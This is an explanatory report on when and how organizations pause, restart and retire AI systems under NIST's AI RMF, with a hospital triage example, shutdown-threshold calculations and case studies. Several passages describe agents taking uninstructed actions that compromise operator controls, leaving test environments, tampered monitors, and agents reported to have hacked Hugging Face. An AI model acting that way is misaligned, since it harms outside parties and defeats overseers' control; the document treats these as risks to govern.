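Suppose the hospital bought its triage model to shorten the average wait. Two patients arrive together, one needing 60 minutes with the only doctor and the other 10. The average wait is 30 minutes if the longer case goes first (0 and 60) and 5 minutes if the shorter case does (0 and 10). A model that learns this will keep putting quick cases ahead of older patients with complicated illnesses, some of whom will get worse while they wait. It is achieving its stated purpose, so a manager could claim that MANAGE 2.4 does not apply. That claim would fail if the hospital had also written down that the sickest patients come first, which is a good reason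 to include safety in the statement of purpose.

A team that looks only for cyberattacks can also miss this kind of harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plan came out of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

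A system can also depart from its purpose without hurting anyone. For example, the night nurses might start using the triage scores to guess how many beds the morning shift will need. NIST accepts in the Playbook that performance inconsistent with intended use does not always increase risk. Under MANAGE 2.4, the hospital should have the means to stop such a system, but using them here would be excessive. The hospital should instead test whether the scores predict demand for beds, then either add this use to its records or tell the nurses to stop. An unexplained change in the model's behavior deserves more attention. If the model starts scoring some patients twice, this may not harm anyone, but the same fault could later drop patients from the queue.

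### When to act and what to prepare

The Playbook lists five circumstances in which an organization may need to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system. The examples here are for the triage model:

- **The system reaches the end of its lifetime.** The vendor stops supporting it.
- **Risks exceed the organization's tolerance.** Too many seriously ill patients wait too long.
- **The organization lacks the capacity to reduce the risk adequately.** The repair needs specialists whom the hospital can't hire.
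- **The feasible remedies would not satisfy laws, norms or standards.** The only remedy would use patient records that privacy law puts off limits.
- **Monitoring reveals an approaching risk, and no remedy will be ready in time.** Flu season is two weeks away, and the model scores flu patients badly.

None of these depends on intended use, so they cover the older patients whom the model leaves waiting. But NIST says only that stopping "may be necessary" in such cases. Under MANAGE 2.3, it gives firmer advice to decommission systems that exceed risk tolerances, but leaves out the temporary steps. A hospital would do better to disengage the model at once and retire it only if nobody can repair it.

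The Playbook's suggested actions for MANAGE 2.4 include regular reviews of backup arrangements. For the triage model, the backup is nurses who still know how to prioritize patients without it. If this takes them three minutes longer per patient, a department with 500 patients a week needs 25 more hours of nursing time. The hospital should arrange those hours in advance, or the charge nurse will hesitate to disengage the model on a busy night. NIST also suggests working out the upstream and downstream consequences of disengaging a system. For example, if the morning shift uses the model's scores to plan beds, disengaging the model will disrupt that planning too.

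Other suggested actions are to preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review, and to look for the root cause of each bypass or deactivation. IT staff should save the version of the model that made the errors, along with the patients' data, the scores and the nurses' corrections, before they reinstall the model, because reinstalling it may erase that version. Reviewers should also find out how long the staff took to act and what delayed them.

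### Setting a trigger

NIST tells organizations to set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system but gives no values. Suppose the triage model normally gets 2 percent of its 500 weekly decisions wrong, or 10 on average, and the hospital switches it off after any week with 20 or more errors. If errors are independent of each other and the error rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* errors in a week is:

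C(500, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(500 − *k*)

C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions out of 500. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 20 to 500 gives the probability that the hospital switches off the model that week. At the normal rate of 2 percent, that probability is about 0.3 percent, so a false alarm should occur about once in six years.

The rule is much worse at detecting a real problem. If the error rate doubles to 4 percent, the model makes 20 errors in an average week and has only a 53 percent chance of reaching the trigger each week. The average delay is 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9 weeks. At 10 more errors a week than usual, patients suffer about 19 extra errors before the model reaches the trigger. There is also a 5 percent chance that the model will still be running after four weeks.

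A lower trigger shortens the delay but causes more false alarms:

| Errors in a week that trigger a shutdown | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Weekly chance of catching a rise to 4% | Average delay | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One in about 6 years | 53% | 1.9 weeks | 19 |
| 17 | One in about 9 months | 78% | 1.3 weeks | 13 |
| 15 | One in about 12 weeks | 90% | 1.1 weeks | 11 |

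Whether a lower trigger is worthwhile depends on the backup. If nurses working without the model get 3 percent of priorities wrong, they make 15 errors a week. Switching off a sound model for a week therefore adds 5 errors, as does leaving a faulty one on for a week. Lowering the trigger from 20 to 15 causes about four more needless shutdowns a year, but the hospital catches each doubling of the error rate about 0.8 weeks sooner. If every shutdown lasts a week, the lower trigger reduces total errors only if the rate doubles more than five times a year. If staff can recognize a false alarm within a day, one doubling a year is enough. The hospital may gain more from investigating quickly than from adjusting the trigger. If the nurses' own error rate were 5 percent, switching off the model at 4 percent would increase errors.

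The hospital could also set stronger responses for higher error counts. At 15 errors, a second nurse could start checking every score, and at 20 the charge nurse could disengage the model.

Small deteriorations are harder to catch and can do more damage in total. If the error rate rises to 3 percent, the chance of reaching the trigger of 20 errors in a given week is about 12 percent, so the model runs for about eight weeks on average before reaching it. In that time it makes 41 extra errors, more than twice as many as when the rate doubles. Counting errors over four-week blocks, with a trigger of 55, would catch this smaller rise in about five weeks and cause about as few false alarms.

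These figures hold only if staff find all the errors. If they notice only half, a true rate of 4 percent looks like 2 percent, and the hospital will almost never switch the model off. A count also gives a short unnecessary wait the same weight as a missed heart attack. The hospital should add a rule to disengage the model after a single death or near-death linked to a score, while staff investigate.

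A weekly count is far too slow for some systems. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a much quicker rule that OpenAI now has for training and testing its most capable models with tools. When an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike the hospital's trigger, which requires evidence of a fault before anyone stops the model, OpenAI's rule requires staff to show that nothing is wrong before work may continue. This will cause more needless pauses, but that is reasonable when the alternative might be an attack on another organization's computers.

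### Restarting as a separate decision

Whoever stops a system often has to act quickly on weak evidence. Restarting it is usually less urgent and should require more evidence. The original approval isn't enough to justify a restart, because it relied on evidence that did not predict the failure. The Playbook suggests setting criteria for redeploying updated components, and retiring but preserving those that cannot meet them.

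If the hospital restarts the triage model because its errors have gone back down, it may restart a model that still needs repair. Suppose it disengages the model, runs it in the background for a week and restarts it if it makes fewer than 20 errors. An unrepaired model with a 4 percent error rate would pass 47 percent of the time. If the test allowed at most 12 errors, that model would pass only about 4 percent of the time, while a model with the normal 2 percent rate would pass 79 percent of the time. The hospital can run this test only if it disengaged the model without deactivating it, or if it can run the model again on stored data.

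The case for restarting is stronger if the hospital's engineers can explain what went wrong. The hospital could require them to identify the cause, show that the repaired model scores the affected patients correctly, and test it on similar patients whose records they did not use for the repair. But sometimes there is no cause to find. If the underlying error rate doubles in 1 week out of 100, about 37 percent of the weeks with 20 or more errors are due to chance. If the hospital insisted on an explanation, it could keep a sound model off indefinitely.

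Testing the model in the background first could let the hospital restart it without knowing why the alarm occurred, as long as the hospital kept the extra nurses on duty for a while. After an alarm, the chance that the error rate really has doubled is about 63 percent. A week of background testing with 12 or fewer errors reduces this chance to about 7 percent, and a second such week reduces it to less than 1 percent.

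An organization can also restart in stages. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI then assessed individual workloads in its research clusters before letting them resume. The hospital could begin with the day shift, when senior doctors are present. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can be faster because that version already has a record, but someone should still check that the record applies to current conditions.

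### Leadership approval under the October 2026 Key Practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives more detailed federal guidance on restarting. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, so it covers systems that are running but not yet deployed. The practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

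NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" for an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, even if the actions affect nobody outside the organization. An agent that leaves its test environment and does nothing further could therefore cause an incident, whereas under MANAGE 2.4 an organization might dismiss this as a harmless departure from intended use. However, the definition excludes some actions that are inconsistent with intended use. If an attacker tricks an agent into stealing data, the agencies treat the theft as instructed, so the trick is not in itself an SI control incident. The theft is still plainly inconsistent with the agent's intended use, and a developer needs a shutdown rule for both uninstructed actions and actions instructed by an attacker.

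Organizations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failures of controls, and monitors that stop working or that someone has tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The provision on monitors covers failures that simple triggers like the hospital's miss. If nurses stop recording errors, the weekly count falls to zero and the triage model appears to perform perfectly. The National Law Review adds that the response should include automatically shutting down the affected activity and pausing similar agents, which makes sense because agents built on the same model may share the fault.

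The practices also call for a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment. Work should start or resume only when leadership is satisfied with the risk, and The Vanguard USA specifies senior leadership. The National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs, which saves effort on routine work. After an incident, however, leaders should not rely on an earlier assessment, because the incident may have disproved its assumptions.

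The same summary lists the evidence to collect before a restart. People verify the key facts of the incident, and models from outside the agent's model family cross-check them. The organization confirms that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It then documents the decision to restart and the residual risk it has accepted.

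This is more demanding than the Playbook, but the summaries don't specify a level of risk at which leaders must refuse. Executives decide whether they are "satisfied", and their company may be losing money and time while the work is on hold. The practices also recommend that independent external auditors assess an organization's controls and monitoring, but a company could still restart before the auditors finish.

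OpenAI's current process raises a similar question about who approves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, but "may" leaves unclear which decisions must reach either body.

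OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, 2026, after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Findings like these are most useful to leaders before they approve a restart, when they can still make repairs a condition of approval.

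## Retiring a system without causing new harm

The hospital may decide not to restart its triage model. Section 1.2.3 says that work should cease "in a safe manner". GOVERN 1.7 comes closest to explaining what that means for a system already in use. It calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely, without increasing risks or decreasing the organization's trustworthiness.

The condition about risk needs a baseline. If the hospital compared retiring the model with continuing to run it, it could never retire a model that did any good, because some patients would wait longer without it. It makes more sense to compare different ways of retiring the model. The condition about trustworthiness covers more than reputation. A hospital that quietly deleted the records of its model's errors might protect its reputation, but patients would have less reason to trust the hospital.

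The *Govern* section of NIST's Playbook warns that "irregular or indiscriminate" deletion of AI systems can increase an organization's risk, since regulators or investigators may need a system later. It suggests policies on users' concerns, business continuity, dependent systems, record-keeping and the move to a replacement, but doesn't put them in order.

### The steps of a retirement

For the triage model, a workable order would be:

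1. Find out who and what depends on the model. The morning shift uses its scores to plan beds, and newer nurses may never have set priorities without it.
2. Prepare the replacement. The hospital trains those nurses and gives the morning shift another way to estimate demand for beds.
3. Tell staff, patients and the vendor when the model will go and whom to contact about problems.
4. Reduce use in stages. Nurses take over the day shift first and the night shift later.
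5. Remove access, then the software. IT staff disconnect the model but leave it installed for a month, so that they can reconnect it if a forgotten process fails. They then cancel its permissions and delete it from every live machine, and a colleague checks each one.
6. Store the same evidence as after a temporary shutdown, such as the model's scores, and add the reasons for retiring it.
7. Decide how long to keep the patients' data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. If the vendor holds copies, the hospital gets written confirmation of what will happen to them.
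8. Check afterwards. Three months later, someone looks for patients who wait longer than before and for staff or software still using old scores.

Keeping evidence can conflict with protecting privacy. An investigator could make little sense of the scores without the patients' records, but a breach could expose those records for as long as the hospital holds them. NIST suggests that organizations specify where and for how long they store retired systems. It also recommends preserving whatever people would need to understand or run a system again, including its predictions, usernames and passwords. The hospital should keep the passwords that open the archive and cancel any that still work on live systems. The hospital may also be legally required to keep or delete some material, for example if a regulator orders it to delete a model.

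### When to stop at once

A staged retirement keeps a faulty system running for longer. Suppose the triage model makes 20 errors a week, and nurses who have had time to prepare would make 15. If the hospital phases the model out evenly over eight weeks, the model handles half the patients on average:

extra errors = (20 − 15) × 8 × ½ = 20

If the hospital stops the model overnight, unprepared nurses might make 30 errors a week for two weeks. That is 15 more a week than prepared nurses would make, or 30 extra errors in total, so the phase-out is safer. But if the model makes 40 errors a week, the phase-out causes 100 extra errors, and the hospital should stop using the model at once. The two methods cause the same number of extra errors when the model makes 22.5 errors a week.

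The calculation treats all errors alike. An immediate stop is also safer if the next error could kill someone, if an intruder controls the system, or if an AI agent is working around its controls and could do more damage during a phase-out. A staged stop is safer when stopping could itself injure people, as with software that controls a ventilator. In an emergency, the hospital can disengage the triage model immediately and take the remaining steps at a normal pace, since urgency is rarely a reason to delete a model.

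### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of trading code that it had stopped using nine years earlier. The code followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight used a program, SMARS, to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. One function in SMARS, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its live servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in SMARS, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

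In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the order setting, or flag, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check. When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders.

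In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. The SEC says Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million on these positions but does not say over what period. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to a control that would stop new orders.

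Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there as well. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss grew steadily, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

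The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code's installation could have prevented the incident. Deleting Power Peg from the live servers in 2003 would probably have prevented it too. Similarly, if a hospital leaves a retired machine-learning model on a live server and later reuses that model's network address for a new one, a misdirected request can reach the old model. Rolling back to an earlier version can also restore a retired component, so the staff who plan a retirement should check the backups.

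Knight had little reason to keep Power Peg, but a hospital may need its old model as evidence. The hospital can safely keep a copy if no live system can reach it.

### Effects that outlast an algorithm

Deleting a system's code does not reverse the changes people made to accommodate it. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses its title phrase for effects that continue after an organization removes an algorithm. It examines the 2020 grading of A-levels, which are exams that UK-based boards run for students in more than 160 countries. Universities rely on the results for admissions.

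The boards canceled the exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Instead, teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked their students in each subject, with no ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades using data that included the school's past results. The boards released the grades on August 11, and students protested in many countries. On August 17, Cambridge International, one of the two boards that operate in Bangladesh, withdrew the adjusted grades and promised that nobody would receive a grade lower than their teacher's estimate.

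Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, starting in July 2021, and spoke to 44 of the 47 twice. After the boards dropped the algorithm, all 33 students kept the same grades or received higher ones. But the boards had required a ranking without ties because the algorithm needed one as input, and every teacher said they would have graded differently without the ranking. The boards did not have teachers regrade anyone after dropping the algorithm, so the revised grades still reflected that requirement.

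The process also required past results that many schools did not have. Students in Bangladesh often do most of their studying in the 30 to 60 days before an exam, and few of the schools in the study kept detailed records of earlier work. Schools improvised, some by setting five to ten years' worth of old exam papers. Students then blamed their teachers for the results, and one teacher had 83 missed calls within two hours on the day the grades came out.

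The study shows how these effects arose but not how large they were. Nobody knows what grades the teachers would have given without the ranking, and the teachers' own answers to that question came about a year or more after the event. In the second round of interviews, the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint and asked participants to reflect on it, which may have encouraged them to agree with it. Some of the distress probably came from the pandemic and the canceled exams. The explanation for the grades is still convincing, because the boards kept the estimates that teachers had made under the algorithm's rules.

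An organization can look for such effects by listing everything it created to make a system work, and then decide what to redo. The exam boards could have asked teachers for new estimates without a ranking, though this would have kept students waiting for university places. The triage model's old scores remain in the hospital's patient records. If engineers train a new model on those records, it may learn the old model's mistakes, so the hospital should label the scores or leave them out of the training data.

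### Users who depend on a model

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers because many had objected, and some had become attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In its announcement of the second withdrawal, OpenAI (2026) explained that subscribers had said they needed more time to move some of their work to another model and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth.

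The second withdrawal was more gradual. OpenAI announced it on January 29, 2026, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then the company had given users more control over the personality of newer models, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up by users for particular tasks.

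Usage figures don't show how much people depend on a model. If ChatGPT had 100 million users on a given day, 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people. Those who still chose an old model six months after its replacement arrived were probably among the most attached to it. They had 15 days' notice, while business customers had 64 days for their custom GPTs. OpenAI had pointed to GPT-5.1 as one of the models with an improved personality, but retired it on March 11. Anyone who had switched to it in February had to switch again within four weeks.

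Users' attachment to GPT-4o is also a reason to retire it. The Decoder describes the model's style as people-pleasing, and a user who relies on a model because it always agrees may be better off without it. That user may still suffer if it disappears suddenly. A longer notice period, with advice on changing models, would ease the transition without keeping the model available permanently.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API after February 13, so OpenAI had removed it from one product but had not decommissioned it.

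### Preserving retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company. The commitment lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, but storing the weights is cheap. A company that keeps the weights can bring a model back, investigate an old incident or repeat an experiment.

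In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the commitment but notes that nobody would have to keep the weights if Anthropic closed. He suggests arranging for someone else to take them over until it is safe to publish them. Stored weights also need protection from theft, because a model that Anthropic retired as dangerous would be just as dangerous if someone stole it.

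Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records any preferences they express, partly because it is uncertain whether they have moral status. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users. Anthropic then created a standard process and a support page for people changing models. A model's answers depend on its training and on how the interviewer asks, so they are weak evidence of any preferences it may have, though the support page is useful even if the model has none.

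Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept the model available after retirement because it was popular, but did not promise to do the same for later models.

### Why developers cannot recall open weights

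A developer can control who uses a model while it keeps the weights private, but not after it publishes them for anyone to download. People can then copy the weights, run them on their own machines and pass them on without contacting the developer. The developer can take down its download page, change the license for future versions and ask websites to remove copies, but it cannot remotely delete files from other people's computers. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, and they don't have to install a corrected version.

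The mechanisms in MANAGE 2.4 work only for the copies an organization controls. A company that builds a product on an open model can retire its own copy, and NIST suggests under MANAGE 3.2 that organizations decommission pre-trained models that exceed their risk tolerance. The original developer can only warn such companies about a fault, and may not know who they are.

A developer has to make most of the decision about stopping an open model before releasing it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its model has a flaw that criminals could use to cause $10 million of damage a month. If it runs the model on its own servers and shuts it down after three months, the flaw would cause $30 million of damage, so the expected damage is $0.6 million. If it publishes the weights and criminals use them for five years, the flaw would cause $600 million of damage, so the expected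 damage is $12 million. To make publication no riskier than hosting, the developer would need enough evidence to lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw to 0.1 percent.

Five years may be too long if defenses improve, and the extra damage is smaller if criminals could use a similar open model anyway. Irreversibility also has benefits. A hospital with its own copy of an open model can keep using it after the developer retires the model, and researchers can repeat old experiments. For a model with little potential for serious harm, these benefits may easily justify publication.

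For a more capable model, the developer could first offer access through its own servers and publish the weights only after a period of monitoring. Monitoring would reveal some faults while the developer can still withdraw the model. It would not show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so testers should try to remove them before the developer decides whether to publish.

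## Cases in which organizations withdrew AI systems

An organization can have a launch gate, a shutdown trigger and a retirement plan and still keep using a system it should stop using. It may eventually stop because of its own risk assessment, the system's failure at its purpose, cost, public exposure, or action by a regulator or court. These causes often overlap. For example, a newspaper story can lead an agency to check whether its software works, and the agency may then say it dropped the software because it didn't work.

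### Two studies of withdrawn systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or canceled. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 cases, of which 33 were in North America and 32 involved policing or law. For each case they recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced the decision:

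| Factor | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Government agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
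| Other | 5 |
| Company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per case, so the most common factor wasn't necessarily the decisive one. Of the 19 cases counted under legal action, only ten were legal challenges, and the other nine were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the agency stopped using the system before a court reviewed it.

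Another 2020 count in the study groups the cases by stage. Governments canceled 31 systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The remaining 18 cases were preemptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and some of those places may never have had a system to withdraw. Excluding the bans, 72 percent of the 43 cancellations came when the system was already affecting people.

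Some agencies kept using systems for years after the harm was clear. Australia's "robodebt" system ran for nearly four years and sent thousands of incorrect demands for repayment of welfare benefits. For two years, Michigan used a system that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, commissioned an independent review, and decided not to continue. This is one of the cases in the study closest to the process NIST describes, though the trial took four years.

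*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms (60 percent) by the time of the study. The researchers chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation to reconstruct, so this percentage does not estimate how often such campaigns succeed. They built a timeline for each case, coded details such as the type of harm and how the system ended, and sorted the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death.

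Most of the abandoned systems ended because the organization that built or used them chose to stop, and laws or courts ended fewer. Johnson and colleagues don't count the reasons for these choices, and few organizations explained them publicly. A formally voluntary decision can still follow outside pressure. After the Associated Press published a story about tools that screen child-welfare calls, a US senator contacted Oregon's human services department, which dropped its own tool two weeks after the story.

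Withdrawals that depended on existing laws took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to challenge an algorithm that cut Medicaid budgets. Consumer products tended to be withdrawn sooner than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. Chatbot users can post its mistakes online, but people flagged by a secret fraud model may not know they have anything to complain about.

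Neither study shows how often organizations withdraw AI systems for commercial reasons. Redden and colleagues looked only at government systems, and Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as stopping because of actual or potential harm. A company that drops a harmless model because the model is unprofitable falls outside both studies.

### Five withdrawals compared

Three of the five cases below (Amazon, SyRI and Tessa) come from Johnson and colleagues' set. The times run from the first clear warning on the public record, so the real delays may have been longer.

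| | Amazon's hiring tool | Zillow Offers | SyRI | Cruise's robotaxis | Tessa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Rate job applicants | Buy homes and resell them at a profit | Identify possible benefit and tax fraud | Carry passengers without a driver | Help people with eating and body-image concerns |
| **What went wrong** | Bias against women and nearly random results | Large errors in price forecasts | Violation of the right to private life | A car dragged an injured pedestrian | Advice that could trigger an eating disorder |
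| **Who noticed** | Amazon's own specialists | Outside observers and Zillow | Civil society groups | Cruise and state regulators | An activist |
| **Who decided** | Amazon | Zillow | A court | A state regulator, then Cruise and its owner | The charity that ran it |
| **Warning to stop** | Up to two years | About six months | About two years from the lawsuit | 22 days from the crash | Two days |
| **What replaced it** | Recruiters, who had never relied on it alone | Services that don't require Zillow to own homes | No direct successor | Driver assistance in private cars | No equivalent service |

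**Amazon** began building software in 2014 to identify the best job applicants from their resumes. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported, based on five unnamed sources, that the software gave candidates one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon knew that it treated men and women unequally for technical jobs. The model had learned from past applications, most of which came from men. Amazon edited the model to remove particular biases but could not be sure that it would not develop others, and had disbanded the team by early 2017.

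People usually remember Amazon's recruiting tool as a case of discrimination, but Arab News (2018) also reported that it was returning results "almost at random" when Amazon shut it down. It would have been useless even without the bias. The closest provision in the AI RMF is MANAGE 1.1, because the tool did not achieve its purpose and Amazon decided to stop developing it.

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018. It needed to forecast prices three to six months ahead and aimed to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. On Zillow Group's earnings call (2021), its chief executive said results had swung from a 5.76 percent gain in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth.

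The unexpected gain was also a warning, since it was well outside Zillow's target range. But a company that sells homes can look successful when its price forecasts are too low. *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022) describes how a rising market and a record quarterly profit encouraged Zillow to buy faster, even as its algorithm began to perform poorly in the spring of 2021. That summer, Zillow paid $350,000 for a house near Cincinnati whose owners had asked for $338,500. It sold the house three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6 percent before costs.

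The Real Deal (2021) reported that people outside Zillow had questioned its prices for months, yet the company bought almost 10,000 homes in the third quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow paused new offers in mid-October and blamed a labor shortage. Two weeks later, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Kahn (2021) reported that a Bank of America review of more than 300 of Zillow's homes also found that the company had vastly overpaid in some cities.

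Zillow did have a labor shortage that kept it from renovating homes fast enough. But its first explanation left out the more serious problem. This omission is a reason for caution about studies that rely on organizations' own explanations for stopping.

Zillow's decision is the clearest example here of a company applying its own risk tolerance. Its chief executive said it would be "naive" to assume that surprises like the pandemic would not happen again, so the company did not simply adjust its models and continue. He described the volatility as beyond the company's "tolerance level" and feared that a larger operation might eventually endanger the whole company. Under MANAGE 1.3 of the AI RMF, this is avoiding a risk. Zillow stopped in stages, going ahead with purchases already under contract although it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on those homes. Canceling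 those purchases might have saved money but would have left sellers without a buyer.

**Tessa** was a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. In May 2023, 15 months after its launch, the press reported that NEDA was dismissing its helpline staff, who had voted to unionize, and would direct people to Tessa. Five days later, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight. A NEDA vice president accused the activist of lying, then withdrew the accusation. Within two days of the post, NEDA announced it would shut Tessa down.

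NEDA's shutdown of Tessa fits MANAGE 2.4 because the chatbot was meant to help people with eating disorders but was giving advice that could cause one. NEDA could act quickly because Tessa was a separate product that no other system depended on. However, NEDA had planned for Tessa to replace its helpline and had removed the helpline before finding out whether Tessa was safe, so after the shutdown it could offer neither.

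**Cruise**, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise denied withholding video of the dragging, but later admitted to giving a federal regulator a false report about the crash.

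Two days after the suspension, Cruise also halted its driverless cars in other states. The halt resembles what the cessation provision in section 1.2.3 calls for, because severe harm had occurred and the car's behavior after the collision was a fault that could recur. The state's action did not depend on proof that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. A regulator can make that comparison only if it trusts the company's evidence, and Cruise had damaged that trust.

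After a regulator forced a temporary stop, Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human safety drivers. General Motors permanently ended the robotaxi work that December by withdrawing its funding, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

**SyRI** combined data from Dutch public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Ministry officials devised it in 2014 and four local authorities used it, according to Dutch News' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Five organizations, including the privacy group Privacy First, and two individuals challenged it in court, according to The Hague District Court's judgment of February 5, 2020. The court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, states that the law behind SyRI did not comply with Article 8 of the convention, which protects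 private and family life. The judges considered the system too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified.

Johnson and colleagues write that SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but they seem to have confused it with a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. The court did not decide how accurate SyRI was, and a perfectly accurate version could still have been illegal. The nearest provision in the AI RMF is GOVERN 1.1, under which organizations understand and manage their legal obligations, but the framework is voluntary and has no equivalent of a court ruling.

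Amazon, Zillow and the Dutch government cannot have used the AI RMF, because NIST published it after they had withdrawn their systems. Cruise and NEDA could have used it, but there is no public evidence that either did. The framework's provisions describe these decisions reasonably well, but none of the five cases shows that the framework causes organizations to withdraw AI systems.

### Apple and New York City

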